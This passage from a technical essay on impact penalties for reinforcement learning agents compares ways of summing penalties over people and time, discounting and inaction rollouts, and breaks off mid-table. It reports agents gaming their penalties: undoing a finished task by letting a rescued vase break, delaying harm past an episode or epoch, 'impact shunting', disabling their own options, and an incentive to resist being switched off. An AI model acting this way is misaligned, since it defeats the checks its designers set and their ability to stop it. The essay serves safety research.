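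The minimum is also a problem when somebody is badly off for reasons the agent cannot affect. That person's value sets the minimum, so the agent can harm everyone else down to the same level without penalty. Differences of scale can have a similar effect, because if one person's values run down to −1,000 and everyone else's stop at −10, the minimum may never depend on anyone else. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may have very different scales, and suggest that the coefficients might correct for this.

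In their rule for the worst-off individual, however, a larger coefficient can turn the agent's attention away from the person it was meant to protect. The rule multiplies each person's expected value by their coefficient and takes the smallest product. If two people have expected values of 3 and 5, and both coefficients are 1, the agent attends to the first. If the designer doubles the first person's coefficient to protect them more, their product rises to 6 and the agent attends to the second person instead. With negative values, as in the doll example, a larger coefficient works as intended.

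*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses a soft version of the worst case, in which everyone counts but the least powerful count most. It measures a person's power in bits, so someone who can reliably choose between two outcomes has 1 bit. When the inequality parameter ξ is 3, no gain to seven others who start with 1 bit each can make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to none, but a gain to eight such people can if each ends up with more than 2 bits.

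### Variables first or time first

Each of these rules has to be used with a rule for combining penalties over time, and the result can depend on which of the two the designer applies first. For example, a designer might penalize changes to two variables, A and B, over two steps, using a maximum across variables and a sum across time.

| What the agent changes, by 1 each time | Largest change at each step, then added up | Changes to each variable added up, then the largest |
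|---|---|---|
| A and B at the same step | 1 | 1 |
| A at the first step, B at the second | 2 | 1 |
| A at both steps | 2 | 2 |

The two orders give different results in the middle row. If the designer combines variables first, the agent can halve its penalty by making both changes at once. If the designer combines time first, the timing makes no difference, but changing the same variable twice brings a larger penalty than changing two variables once each. With a sum across variables and a maximum across time, combining variables first gives the agent the opposite incentive, because the penalty is 2 for changing A and B together and 1 for changing them one after the other. When both rules are sums, or both are maxima, the order of combining doesn't matter.

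The difference becomes important when the variables stand for people. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to send 80,000 doses of vaccine to countries A and B over four months. One sends 20,000 a month to A for two months and then to B for two months. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses under either plan, so a score based only on the final result is the same for both plans. Adding the two countries' holdings at the end of each month also gives both plans the same score, since the totals always match.

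A minimum across countries does separate the two plans. If the score is the number of doses that the worse-supplied country holds at the end of each month, added up over the four months, the first plan gets 60,000 and the second 100,000. Adding up each country's months first and then taking the lower total gives the same two scores. But a third plan, with shipments of 20,000 to A, B, B and A in turn, gets 80,000 if the minimum is taken each month and 100,000 if it is taken at the end. The scores differ because each country is behind for part of the time, but their totals over the four months are equal. Whether to count this plan as even is a judgment about fairness.

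Most impact penalties combine variables before they combine time steps, because the return adds up one deviation per step. Heitzig and Potham similarly combine across people before time, and give mostly practical reasons. This order produces a measure of everyone's power at the present moment, which can serve as a reward for reinforcement learning or as part of a constraint. They add that applied economists commonly use this order when they weigh one generation against another, as in climate economics, while welfare philosophers more often start with each person's whole life.

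Combining over time first is harder to compute when the rule across variables is a maximum. The largest of several totals can't be found by adding up one number per step, so the agent has to keep a running total for every variable to calculate the penalty for its next action.

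## Summing over time: what a lasting change costs

Under a penalty on levels, the agent pays for a lasting change again at every step until the episode ends. Suppose the change has a deviation of d, and the agent makes it at step t of an episode whose T steps run from 0 to T − 1. Without discounting, the total is

(T − t) · d

In a task that never ends, with discount γ, the total counted from the moment of the change is

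d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ)

A lasting change therefore incurs a total penalty of about 33 times its deviation if γ is 0.97, 100 times if γ is 0.99 and 250 times if γ is 0.996. A designer who raises γ to make the agent give more weight to future task rewards also increases the penalty for every broken vase.

### How the length of an episode changes the price

Because the penalty is summed over the episode, the right λ depends on how long the episode lasts. Suppose that making an omelette earns a reward of 10, that taking a shortcut that breaks a vase saves 1, and that either one causes a deviation of 0.5 that starts at the first step and lasts until the end. In a 20-step episode, the penalty for each is 10λ, so the agent makes the omelette and avoids the vase if λ is between 0.1 and 1. In a 200-step episode, the penalty is 100λ and the range is 0.01 to 0.1. A λ of 0.5, chosen for the short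 episode, would therefore stop the agent from making the omelette in the long one, while a λ of 0.05, chosen for the long episode, would let it break the vase in the short one.

As in the storeroom, the total penalty also shrinks as the episode nears its end. With λ at 0.5 and 20 steps, the total penalty for breaking the vase at step t is 0.25 × (20 − t), which drops below 1 in the last three steps. An agent that goes round the vase at step 2 will walk through it at step 17 if the shortcut still saves 1. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent can also stop the penalties earlier by getting there sooner.

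The weights that Krakovna and colleagues (2020) use, 1 − γ at each ordinary step and 1 at the final one, remove the dependence on length. They treat γ as the probability that the current task continues, so at each step there is a chance of 1 − γ that a new task begins and the state of the world starts to matter for it. If a change made at step t lasts until the final step N, its discounted total is

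(1 − γ)(γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + … + γᴺ⁻¹)d + γᴺd = γᵗd

N drops out, so the agent gains nothing by finishing early. A discounted penalty on changes would give the same result. If the agent undoes the change at step u, the total is (γᵗ − γᵘ)d, so a change that lasts only a few steps adds little penalty. The refund scheme in SafeLife produces the same total when the baseline and measure are the same.

### Putting the vase back

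At step u of an undiscounted episode, undoing a change of size d avoids a further penalty of (T − u)λd. The agent does best to undo the change whenever the work of undoing it loses less reward than that, and acting sooner avoids more of the penalty. This is useful when the change is a side effect, because an agent that has knocked over a chair then has a reason to pick it up promptly.

An agent can also reduce its total penalty by undoing a change that was the whole point of the task. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) built a small environment to show this. A vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The inaction baseline is the world in which the agent does nothing and the vase breaks, so an agent that has rescued the vase is penalized for the difference at every remaining step of a 20-step episode. It can collect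 the reward, put the vase back on the belt and let it break, after which the world matches the baseline again. Some of their trained agents did this.

Changing λ does not help. Suppose the rescued vase counts as a deviation of 0.2, the agent takes it off at step 2, and by putting it back it can match the baseline from step 4 onwards. The penalty for leaving the vase safe is 18 × 0.2λ = 3.6λ, and putting it back reduces this to 0.4λ. With λ at 10, the agent's total is 14 if it leaves the vase safe and 46 if it destroys it. With λ at 1, the totals are 46.4 and 49.6. Destroying the vase gives the higher total at every λ above zero until λ reaches 125, where the agent no longer gains anything by rescuing it. This assumes, as in this environment, that moving does not reduce the agent's reward. If putting the vase back did reduce it, a small enough λ would leave the vase safe.

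The incentive disappears if the measure assigns no deviation to the rescue. Relative reachability does this when γ_r is 1 and the measure counts only losses, because the agent can always put a rescued vase back on the belt and so has lost no options. If the measure also counts gains, the rescue is a deviation, because the agent can reach more states with a whole vase than with a broken one. The starting-state baseline also avoids the problem in this environment, because the vase was whole at the start, but it brings back the incentive to take the customer's sushi.

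### Closing the door

If offsetting were always bad, a designer could remove the incentive for it by using the stepwise inaction baseline. The agent then receives a penalty for the rescue only at the step where it earns the reward, and putting the vase back would bring a second penalty. The total penalty for a lasting change is d instead of (T − t)d or d/(1 − γ), and the designer no longer has to tune λ to the length of the episode.

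The designer gives up any reward for cleaning up. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give the example of an open front door, where the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door on its way to the shop. With inaction rollouts, the agent has already been penalised for the vase, and a broken vase is now what would happen by default, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Closing it takes an extra step and brings no reward. If the measure also counts gains, closing the door would even bring a second penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a world where the agent stayed at home and the vase is whole, so the agent has a reason to shut the door.

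There is a case for penalizing the agent when it opens the door. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the essay that proposed attainable utility preservation, Turner asks that a measure penalize plans that would have a large impact if somebody disabled the agent halfway through. An agent standing outside an open door is carrying out such a plan, since the vase survives only if the agent keeps working. The problem is that the agent gets no credit when it later deals with the danger.

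Closing the door and putting the vase back are both offsetting, and a penalty based only on distance from the baseline treats them alike. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish them by the purpose of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, so closing it prevents a side effect, the draught. Keeping the vase from breaking is the task itself, so putting it back would undo the result. They would therefore use the inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and rely on the task reward to protect the result. Instead of a single reward for lifting the vase, the agent would receive 1 in every state where the vase is intact. They concede that nobody can expect a reward function to list everything the agent should not do, but they think it is fair to expect it to state what the task is meant to achieve.

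This works because it turns the reward into a level as well. Putting the vase back would now lose 1 in reward and save λd in penalty at each remaining step, so the agent leaves the vase alone if λd is below 1, however many steps remain. If the deviation d is 0.2, this holds for any λ below 5.

Lindner and colleagues give three objections. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its task may also be large enough to make it pursue the finished state regardless of the side effects there. Second, many tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns reward in small amounts along the way. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. This last problem is hard to fix by tuning, because each further step with the vase intact is worth 1 − λd, which is positive under exactly the condition that stops the agent putting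 the vase back. Giving the final state extra weight, as Krakovna and colleagues do for future tasks, might help if being switched off counts as a final state. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is unsolved and needs a new baseline.

The 2023 review *Low impact agency* considers a middle course that limits the inaction baseline to a window of τ steps. The agent could still offset what it did within the window, which covers the door example, but would have no reason to reverse older changes. The review argues that even unwanted offsetting may do little harm soon after the event, while reversing an old change can do a great deal of harm because people may have made decisions that rely on it. If the window moves with the agent, a lasting change adds about τd to the total penalty, which is between the single penalty of the stepwise baseline and the full (T − t)d. The designer has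 to choose τ, and effects that appear after the window closes are not penalized.

Turner also objects to baselines that start from the beginning of the episode. The world where the agent never acted drifts away from the actual one, which Turner compares to the growing gap between two lines that are not parallel. An agent with an old baseline would try to preserve opportunities from a history that ended long ago. If the deviation grows in this way, the formulas above understate the total penalty for an early change, since they hold d constant.

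Another way to separate the task from its side effects is to name the variables that the agent is supposed to change. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) does this for agents that learn skills, each of which controls a few chosen variables. The penalty is a weighted distance between the starting state and the current state, and the weights on the chosen variables are zero. Changing those variables adds no penalty, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by changing them back. For every other variable, the weight is λ divided by the largest possible change, which keeps variables with a wide range from dominating the penalty. The method requires a list of variables, which Krakovna and colleagues count as an extra burden on the designer. It also exempts only the named variables, not the effects of changing them. If the task is to switch on a heater, the heater's setting is exempt, but a penalty on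 the room's temperature still gives the agent a reason to open a window to offset the warming.

### Adding up a penalty for every action

Turner's 2018 essay gives the most detailed defence of penalizing each action separately and adding up the penalties. Suppose an agent plans to open a door, walk across a room and sit down. The penalty for each action is how much attainable utility changes if the agent takes that action and then does nothing, rather than doing nothing from that point on. For opening the door, this means comparing three steps of doing nothing with opening the door and then doing nothing for two steps. For walking, it means comparing opening the door and then doing nothing with opening the door, walking and then doing nothing. For sitting down, it means comparing the first two actions followed by doing nothing with the whole plan. The agent maximizes its task utility minus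 the sum of these penalties.

Each term is an absolute value, so no later action can lower the sum. If one action reduces the value of some goal from 10 to 4 and another restores it to 10, each adds a penalty of 6, and the total is 12 even though the value is back where it started. Turner uses this to prove that the agent can never reduce its penalty by undoing an effect.

The proof doesn't cover offsetting in advance. If the agent expects people to react drastically to its plan, it can first act to weaken their reaction and so avoid the penalty. Turner proposes a test of intent, which adds a prohibitive penalty to any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its goal than doing nothing would. Turner concedes that this may be too strict. It would rule out closing the front door on the way to the shop, because closing the door doesn't bring the agent any closer to the shop.

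A second worry is that a designer could make the penalties too lenient by dividing time in the wrong way. Turner answers it with the triangle inequality, which for three values a, b and c states that

|a − c| ≤ |a − b| + |b − c|

If one action takes the value of a goal from 10 to 4, the penalty is 6. If the designer splits that action in two and the value passes through 7, the penalties are 3 and 3, and the total is still 6. If the value passes through 12, the penalties are 2 and 8, and the total is 10. Splitting an action into finer steps can raise the total but cannot lower it. The same is true of the scaled total, because Turner still divides by the penalty for a single mild action.

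In a predictable environment, the inequality also guarantees that the sum is at least as large as the difference between carrying out the whole plan and doing nothing. The agent therefore can't avoid the penalty for a large change by splitting it into small ones, which is how plan B kept its maximum penalty low in the storeroom.

The guarantee has a drawback, because the sum may be far larger than the net change. Suppose a robot shifts the value of some goal by 0.01 with each movement, alternately up and down. After 1,000 movements the total is 10 and the net change is zero. If the controller runs ten times as fast and the movements stay the same size, the total over the same period becomes 100. The penalty on changes was supposed to make the choice of λ independent of the episode's length, but the choice now depends on the number of small movements, which grows with that length.

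Some of the essay's readers thought that the penalty should not depend on how finely the designer divides actions. Turner agrees that this makes intuitive sense. Applying a single penalty to the difference made by the whole plan would come closer to this, but Turner rejects it as dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the agent would judge the same plan differently at the start and halfway through. The essay leaves open how to treat plans, such as the trip to the shop, whose full impact is low but whose opening steps would have a high impact if the agent stopped there.

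### Penalties already paid

An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses actions based on future rewards and penalties. Earlier penalties count toward its return, but it can no longer change them, so they don't affect its next choice. Turner points out that an unlucky agent can therefore exceed any intended limit.

Suppose a button works half the time, a success is worth 1, and each press has a penalty of 0.2. A sensible plan made in advance would include at most five presses, because the penalties for more would total over 1. But each press is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in expectation, whatever happened before, so the agent keeps pressing after five failures, and even after fifty, unless it revises its belief about the button. After fifty presses, it has caused ten times the impact it would have accepted at the outset.

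Turner's fix carries past penalties forward. Any plan that includes an action starts with the penalties the agent has already accumulated, while a plan to do nothing starts from zero. After five failures, an active plan starts at −1. A success could at most cancel that, and the next press would add a further penalty of 0.2. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent stops. It might well stop sooner, depending on the plans it considers.

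Without carrying, λ sets how heavily impact is penalized, and the agent may cause as much impact as it finds worthwhile. Carrying adds a limit on the total, so the agent has to remember how much it has used. The limit is an improvement if the damage adds up to something grave. If each press does 0.2 worth of damage and nothing worse follows from the accumulation, the agent can reasonably keep trying, because the penalty for each press already accounts for the harm.

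### An agent that ties its own hands

Summing over actions has another weakness. The agent can be time-inconsistent, meaning that it would give up some reward to restrict its own later choices. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) traces this to measures such as attainable utility, which depend on what the agent could achieve if it tried its best, and not to the stepwise baseline, which starts afresh at every step. By making itself temporarily unable to pursue the auxiliary goals, an agent can keep their attainable values from changing while it works, and so avoid most of the penalties. Turner's proof that the summed penalty is consistent doesn't rule this out, because it takes the agent's set of actions as fixed.

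If the measure depends only on states, and not on the agent's options, the penalty is an ordinary reward function and the inconsistency formally disappears. Armstrong calls the result "kinda" time-consistent, because instead of giving up an action, the agent can move to a state where that action has no effect, which is equivalent in practice. One reader replied that much depends on who calculates the penalty. An outside evaluator that kept assuming the agent had its full set of actions would not lower the penalty when the agent did this.

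### Letting the steps cancel

Turner's sums cannot cancel because of the absolute values. If the step penalties keep their signs, they can cancel completely. Let D_t be the distance of the state at step t from some reference state, such as the starting state, so that D_0 = 0. Suppose that for moving from one state to the next the agent pays

γD_{t+1} − D_t

When the agent adds these up with discounting, each distance appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus:

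(γD_1 − D_0) + γ(γD_2 − D_1) + γ²(γD_3 − D_2) + … = γᵀD_T

The terms for all states between the first and the last cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum. With γ = 0.8, the storeroom robot that broke six cups at once and mended them at step 3 would receive penalties of 4.8, −1.2, −1.2 and −6. After discounting, these add up to 4.8 − 0.96 − 0.768 − 3.072 = 0. The SafeLife refund, which does not correct for the delay, left a total penalty of 2.93 in the same case.

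The distance-impact penalties in *All's Well That Ends Well*, by Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, likewise depend only on the final impact. They work with model-free algorithms, which learn from experience without a model of the environment, so the designer doesn't need inaction rollouts. The paper proves when a badly chosen penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, and bounds the error otherwise. In a range of gridworlds, the penalties prevented side effects and still let the agents complete their tasks. An earlier paper, *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), also bases its measure of impact on a potential, a number assigned to each state, like D here. However, it treats low impact as a separate objective from the task.

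The total in the telescoping formula above shrinks as the episode gets longer, because γᵀ does. If the task never ends and the distance has an upper limit, the total goes to zero and the penalty doesn't affect which policy is best. The designer therefore needs an episode that ends and a final state whose distance still counts. Applying a single penalty of γᵀD_T at the end would then give the same best policy. Spreading the penalty over the episode usually makes learning easier, because the agent receives a signal at the step where it does the damage.

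A telescoping penalty also restores the agent's incentives to close the door and to undo the task. If the starting state is the reference and the agent earns its reward for carrying a box across the room, it can lower the penalty by carrying the box back before the episode ends.

The table compares the rules for an undiscounted episode of 20 steps and a deviation of 1. The penalty on changes counts only losses.

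| What the agent does | Sum of levels | Sum of changes | Final state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks something at step 5 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Breaks something at step 19 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blocks a doorway at step 5, clears it at step 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blocks a doorway at step 5, clears it at step 19 | 14 | 1 | 0 |

Only the sum of levels separates the brief obstruction from the long one, but it also gives the brief obstruction the same penalty as permanent damage done at the last step. The rule based on the final state gives neither obstruction a penalty. It also wouldn't penalize an agent for cutting off a building's heating overnight and turning it on again before morning, or for locking somebody in a room until the job was done. It would penalize the agent if the cold burst a pipe, because the pipe would still be broken in the final state, but not if people were only cold for the night.

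The final-state rule also gives the agent no reason to clear the doorway early. It can wait until step 19, but if somebody switches it off at step 18, the doorway stays blocked. Under the sum of levels, each step of waiting adds another λ to the penalty.

The main penalty in Turner's essay has a version of the same problem, because it compares what the agent could achieve after the plan ends. An effect that fades before then, such as a temporary improvement in the agent's own abilities, would not be penalized. Turner therefore calculates the penalty for each action twice, immediately and at the end of the plan, takes the larger value, and sums these values over all actions. This catches a change that an action causes immediately and that later fades, but not one that begins and ends between the two measurements.

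## Discounting and lookahead: when delay makes an effect cheaper

An agent can sometimes lower its penalty by making an effect appear later, without making it any smaller. How much it gains depends on three discounts:

- The discount on the return, γ, shrinks penalties that the agent receives later.
- The discount inside the deviation measure, γ_r, gives less weight to states and goals that the agent needs many steps to reach.
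- The discount on the simulated future, written γ_s here, shrinks effects that surface long after the action that causes them.

Krakovna and colleagues use the same value for γ and γ_s, which makes the two easy to confuse.

### The discount on the return

Suppose an action brings a reward R and a penalty λd at the same step t, adding γᵗ(R − λd) to the return. Delaying the action by k steps multiplies both parts by γᵏ. If R is larger than λd, the agent does best to act at once, because waiting shrinks the net gain. If λd is larger, the agent does best never to act, and it gains by waiting only if it has to act at some point, because the delay then shrinks the net loss.

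Delay pays when the agent can put off the harm and still collect the reward on time, as in plan C in the storeroom. Postponing the harm by k steps then saves λd(1 − γᵏ). With λd = 5 and γ = 0.99, a delay of 100 steps saves 3.17, and the agent would give up almost that much task reward to get it. A long enough delay can even make an unattractive plan attractive. The agent accepts the harm once R is larger than γᵏλd, which means

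k > ln(λd/R) / ln(1/γ)

For a reward of 1 and a penalty of 5, that happens when the harm comes at least 161 steps after the reward.

A penalty applied at the moment of harm misses any harm that comes after the episode's last step. Suppose the storeroom robot overloads a shelf during an episode that ends at step 5, and the shelf collapses at step 6. The robot receives no penalty, however large λ is.

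Discounting also limits how much reward an agent will give up to stop a harm that has already begun. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi et al., 2026) derives conditions under which discounting makes a planner fail to reach its goal, and recommends minimizing true costs such as time or energy instead. An agent can fail to make a repair for a similar reason. Suppose a leak adds a penalty of 1 per step and γ is 0.9, so a leak that never stops has a discounted total of 10. If the agent would lose 12 in reward by repairing the leak, it never does so, although the undiscounted total passes 12 at the thirteenth step. If it would lose 8, it repairs the leak immediately. Because the same discount applies to the leak and the repair, the agent faces the same choice at every step, and planning to make the repair later is never best.

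*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes that discounting can express impatience, stand for an unknown end time and make learning more stable. Of these reasons for discounting, only the unknown end time could justify caring less about a vase that breaks later, and only if nobody will want the vase after the episode ends.

### Separate discounts for reward and penalty

A designer can give the penalty its own discount, γ_c. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020), for example, allows extra constraints on an agent's behaviour that each have their own discount. An action at step t then contributes

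γᵗR − γ_cᵗλd

If γ_c is below γ, the penalty shrinks faster than the reward as the agent waits, so delay can raise the agent's total even when both arrive at the same step. Take R = 10, λd = 20, γ = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.9. Acting at step 0 gives a total of −10. Waiting does not reduce the harm, but the total is positive from step 8 on and highest at step 32, where the discounted reward is 7.25 and the discounted penalty is 0.69.

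If the agent always discounts from step 0, it follows this plan and acts at step 32. If it instead discounts from the current step, as a learner does when it compares only future totals, it faces the same choice at step 32 as at step 0 and puts the action off again.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes such a loop with an agent that can work or play. Playing earns 0.5 per step with a discount of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. Always working is worth 3.00, and playing once before working forever is worth 3.20, so the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, and it ends up always playing, which is worth 1.00. Procrastination prevents the harm in the example with the harmful action, but if the task reward has the steeper discount,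 an agent can put off a clean-up forever in the same way.

Pitis proves that, under a few standard axioms of rational choice, no ordinary reward function can combine objectives with different discounts. Letting the reward depend on what the agent has already done solves this, and takes one extra parameter per objective.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, instead compute the best plan as seen from the start. In their example, two hotel owners, Alice and Bob, each earn $3 million a year. If they each invest $1 million once, they each earn $6 million a year afterwards. Alice, whose discount factor is 2/3, prefers to invest at once, while Bob, whose discount factor is 1/3, prefers never to invest. The sum of their discounted earnings is highest, at about $14.1 million, if they wait exactly two years before investing, compared with $13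 million for investing at once and $13.5 million for never investing. The agent needs a clock to carry out this plan, because the hotel looks the same in each year of waiting.

Bahmani and colleagues also prove that, after a finite number of steps, the best plan follows the preferences of whoever has the highest discount factor, and the others' preferences only break ties. For an impact penalty, this means that if γ_c is below γ, the agent eventually ignores the penalty except when choosing between equally rewarding plans. Raising λ only delays this. If γ_c is above γ, the agent eventually considers the task reward only when choosing between plans with equal penalties.

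A designer who worries about late harm can leave costs undiscounted, but the learning algorithm may bring the discount back. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, discount the reward and limit the plain total of costs over an episode. Their agent still chooses actions with a learned estimate of future cost that has a discount of 0.99. To compare the two, they multiply the limit by

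(1 − γᴴ) / ((1 − γ)H)

where H is the length of the episode. With 1,000 steps this is about 0.1, so a limit of 10 becomes 1. At the start of an episode, the conversion is exact for costs that fall evenly on every step. A single cost of 10 at step 500 has a discounted value of only 0.07 at the start, far below the converted limit. Li and colleagues call the conversion a calibration of scale, and they adjust the weight on costs according to the undiscounted totals of finished episodes. Late costs therefore raise the weight, but the agent's early estimates hardly register them.

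Another approach keeps the discount but reapplies the limit throughout the episode. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) bounds the expected discounted cost from every point the agent can reach, so a harm that seemed negligible at step 0 counts almost in full shortly before it happens.

### The discount inside the measure

The discount factor γ_r discounts a state by how far away it is, not by when a harm occurs. Suppose γ_r is 0.99 and an agent blocks a path, so that a state 5 steps away becomes 15 steps away. Its reachability falls from 0.951 to 0.860, a loss of 0.091. If the agent permanently destroys the only route to a state 300 steps away, the loss is only 0.049. A ten-step detour nearby therefore counts for more than permanent damage far away. In a discussion of impact measures, Turner makes the related point that breaking vases on the other side of the planet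 would never show up in the agent's attainable values.

With γ_r = 1, distance no longer matters, but the measure misses changes that the agent can reverse. Krakovna and colleagues tested undiscounted relative reachability but not undiscounted attainable utility, because calculating the latter had trouble converging.

Raising γ_r doesn't solve the problem of delayed effects, because reachability and attainable utility both assume that the agent will do its best from now on. A vase on a conveyor belt counts as safe as long as the agent could still lift it off. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* measures an action's effect as Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅), where Q_i is the estimated value of an action in state s and ∅ means doing nothing. The method doesn't separately simulate the agent doing nothing, so it can detect a delayed effect only if those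 values already reflect it.

### Simulating what happens if the agent stops

Inaction rollouts run the actual and baseline states forward with the agent idle. At each simulated step k, the program calculates in both branches every V_i, such as the reachability of state i. It then weights each branch's values by (1 − γ_s)γ_sᵏ, adds them up, and compares the two totals.

In the conveyor-belt example, the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, but only in the actual branch, so the agent receives the penalty when it puts the vase down. If a lasting effect of size d surfaces after k steps, its weights add up to

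(1 − γ_s)(γ_sᵏ + γ_sᵏ⁺¹ + …)d = γ_sᵏd

With γ_s = 0.99, the broken vase counts for 98% of its full size, and an effect that surfaces after 100 steps counts for 37%. The weight halves about every 69 steps. For a robot that takes ten actions a second, that is about seven seconds, so an effect that surfaces a minute later counts for about 0.2%.

When γ_s equals γ, simulation doesn't remove the incentive to delay harm. The agent receives a penalty of γᵏd at step t, which contributes γᵗ⁺ᵏd to the discounted total, the same amount as a penalty charged when the harm occurs. But simulation does prevent the agent from avoiding a penalty by delaying harm until after the episode ends, because the model can keep running after the last real step. The robot's penalty then increases when it overloads the shelf.

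If γ_s is closer to 1, delaying an effect reduces the penalty less, but temporary effects also count for less. An immediate effect that lasts ten steps counts for 0.096 of its size with γ_s = 0.99, and only 0.010 with γ_s = 0.999. Effects can also cancel within a simulation, because the program adds up each branch before comparing the branches. With γ_s = 0.99, a loss of 1 for 69 steps followed by a permanent gain of 1 gives a penalty of almost zero.

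In a predictable environment, a program can calculate the weighted total RV_i without storing the whole simulated history:

RV_i(s) = (1 − γ_s)V_i(s) + γ_s · RV_i(I(s))

Here I(s) is the state after one idle step. In Krakovna and colleagues' paper, the recursion has an extra factor of 1 − γ on the last term, which doesn't match the sum they define. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.01, so delayed effects would almost vanish from the sum.

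For effects of size 1, the table shows this weighted comparison (with γ_s = 0.99) next to Turner and colleagues' single comparison (made here at step 10).

| Effect | Compared only at step 10 | Compared at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting, surfaces after 2 steps | 1 | 0.980 |
| Lasting, surfaces after 10 steps | 1 | 0.904 |
| Lasting, surfaces after 11 steps | 0 | 0.895 |
| Lasting, surfaces after 100 steps | 0 | 0.366 |
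| Present only from step 2 to step 6 | 0 | 0.048 |

An agent that delays an effect from step 10 to step 11 avoids the whole penalty under the single comparison, but only 1% of it under the weighted comparison. Within its window, though, the single comparison has the advantage of counting a harm at step 10 as much as an immediate one.

Prediction errors give a designer some reason to discount the simulated future. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a robot will stay safe for the next H steps, and gives distant violations less weight in training because they are less certain. But how quickly predictions become unreliable depends on the environment. A model may be unable to predict reliably where a pedestrian will be in ten seconds, yet predict with high confidence that an unattended bath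 will overflow in ten minutes.

### The end of the epoch

*Towards a New Impact Measure* takes the larger of the immediate and end-of-plan penalties, so an effect that is the same size both times counts once. Adding the penalties would count it twice. The agent could try to hide impact in the smaller penalty, so Turner proposes halving its allowance. This works because the sum of two numbers is at most twice the larger.

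Turner's agent works in epochs of, for example, 100 years, which should be far longer than its normal planning horizon. At each step it finds the best plan for the rest of the epoch and takes the first action. Its record of past penalties resets to zero at the start of the next epoch. Turner also wants the attainable values to be calculated over at least the length of an epoch, so that the immediate measurement covers all of it.

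In one of Turner's gridworlds, the agent has to cross a dog's path without running the dog over. Each action's penalty depends on what would happen if the agent then stood idle until the plan ended, and stopping in the dog's path could be harmful. The agent therefore "bides its time" and crosses near the end of its plan. It completes the task safely, but it avoids a penalty only because few idle steps are left to simulate.

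The same thing could happen with harmful effects near the end of an epoch. Turner acknowledges that the penalty then captures less and less long-term impact, and leaves open how much agents would delay to take advantage of this. Always looking a fixed distance ahead would remove the deadline, but Turner thinks it would make the agent's plans inconsistent over time. Another suggestion is for people to commit to switching off any agent that stays idle for a long time and then starts acting again.

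An agent might also build a mechanism that delays an effect until the epoch is over, which Turner calls impact shunting. Turner's test of intent would probably catch this, because building the mechanism doesn't advance the task, but it would miss harms that are naturally slow. Suppose an agent spills a solvent as part of its work with 20 years left in the epoch, and the solvent takes 30 years to reach the groundwater. The contamination then falls outside the epoch without any extra action by the agent. One reader of the essay objected that an agent might not have to wait for the epoch to end, because it could arrange its surroundings so that acting and doing nothing seemed to leave it equally capable at every step. This would let it prepare a large impact without being penalized along the way.

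### Penalizing an effect before it happens

Rollouts can penalize an agent for a harm that it later prevents. Victoria Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) describes this in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* as a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. In one of her examples, an agent has to drive along a straight road, and further on a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps moving by default.

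With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives the penalty when it accelerates, before it hits the pedestrian. Suppose this penalty is 30 and stopping at the light loses 2 in reward. Ignoring discounting and other effects, the agent loses 30 if it runs the light and 32 if it stops, so it runs the light. The inaction baseline instead compares each outcome with a world where the car never moved and the pedestrian is unharmed. The agent then loses at least 30 if it runs the light and 2 if it stops.

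But the inaction baseline also gives an agent a reason to undo its task. One remedy the essay suggests is to reward the finished state. Another, a compromise for tasks with occasional rewards, is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. In the conveyor-belt environment, the baseline would restart with the rescued vase safe, so the agent would have no reason to put it back. On the road, the agent receives no reward before reaching its destination, so the baseline would still contain an unharmed pedestrian. The method needs rollouts at each restart and at the end to catch effects that haven't happened yet. It also needs rewards to be rare, because if the agent earned one at every step, the baseline would restart at every step and become the stepwise baseline.

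The inaction baseline is also harder to use in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the penalty depends on how many steps have passed as well as on the current state. Vika suggests comparing the agent's state with one state drawn from the simulated idle history. Another option is to choose N at random, simulate N steps of the agent's policy and N steps of inaction, and compare the results once. If the designer draws N with probability (1 − γ)γᴺ, the expected penalty is a discounted average of the deviations. This second option requires a complete model of the environment, whereas inaction rollouts need only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

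## The maximum over time: penalizing only the worst moment

If the penalty is the largest deviation in the episode, the agent gains nothing by delaying an effect within that episode. With d_t for the deviation at step t, the penalty for an episode of T steps is

λ · max(d_0, d_1, …, d_{T−1})

The drawback of this rule is that it gives the agent no incentive to limit how often it causes harm or how long the harm lasts.

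### Harm that costs nothing

Suppose an agent has already caused one deviation of 2 and has ten more chances to cause one. With a penalty on changes and λ = 1, the totals for the whole episode are:

| What the agent does next | Sum | Maximum |
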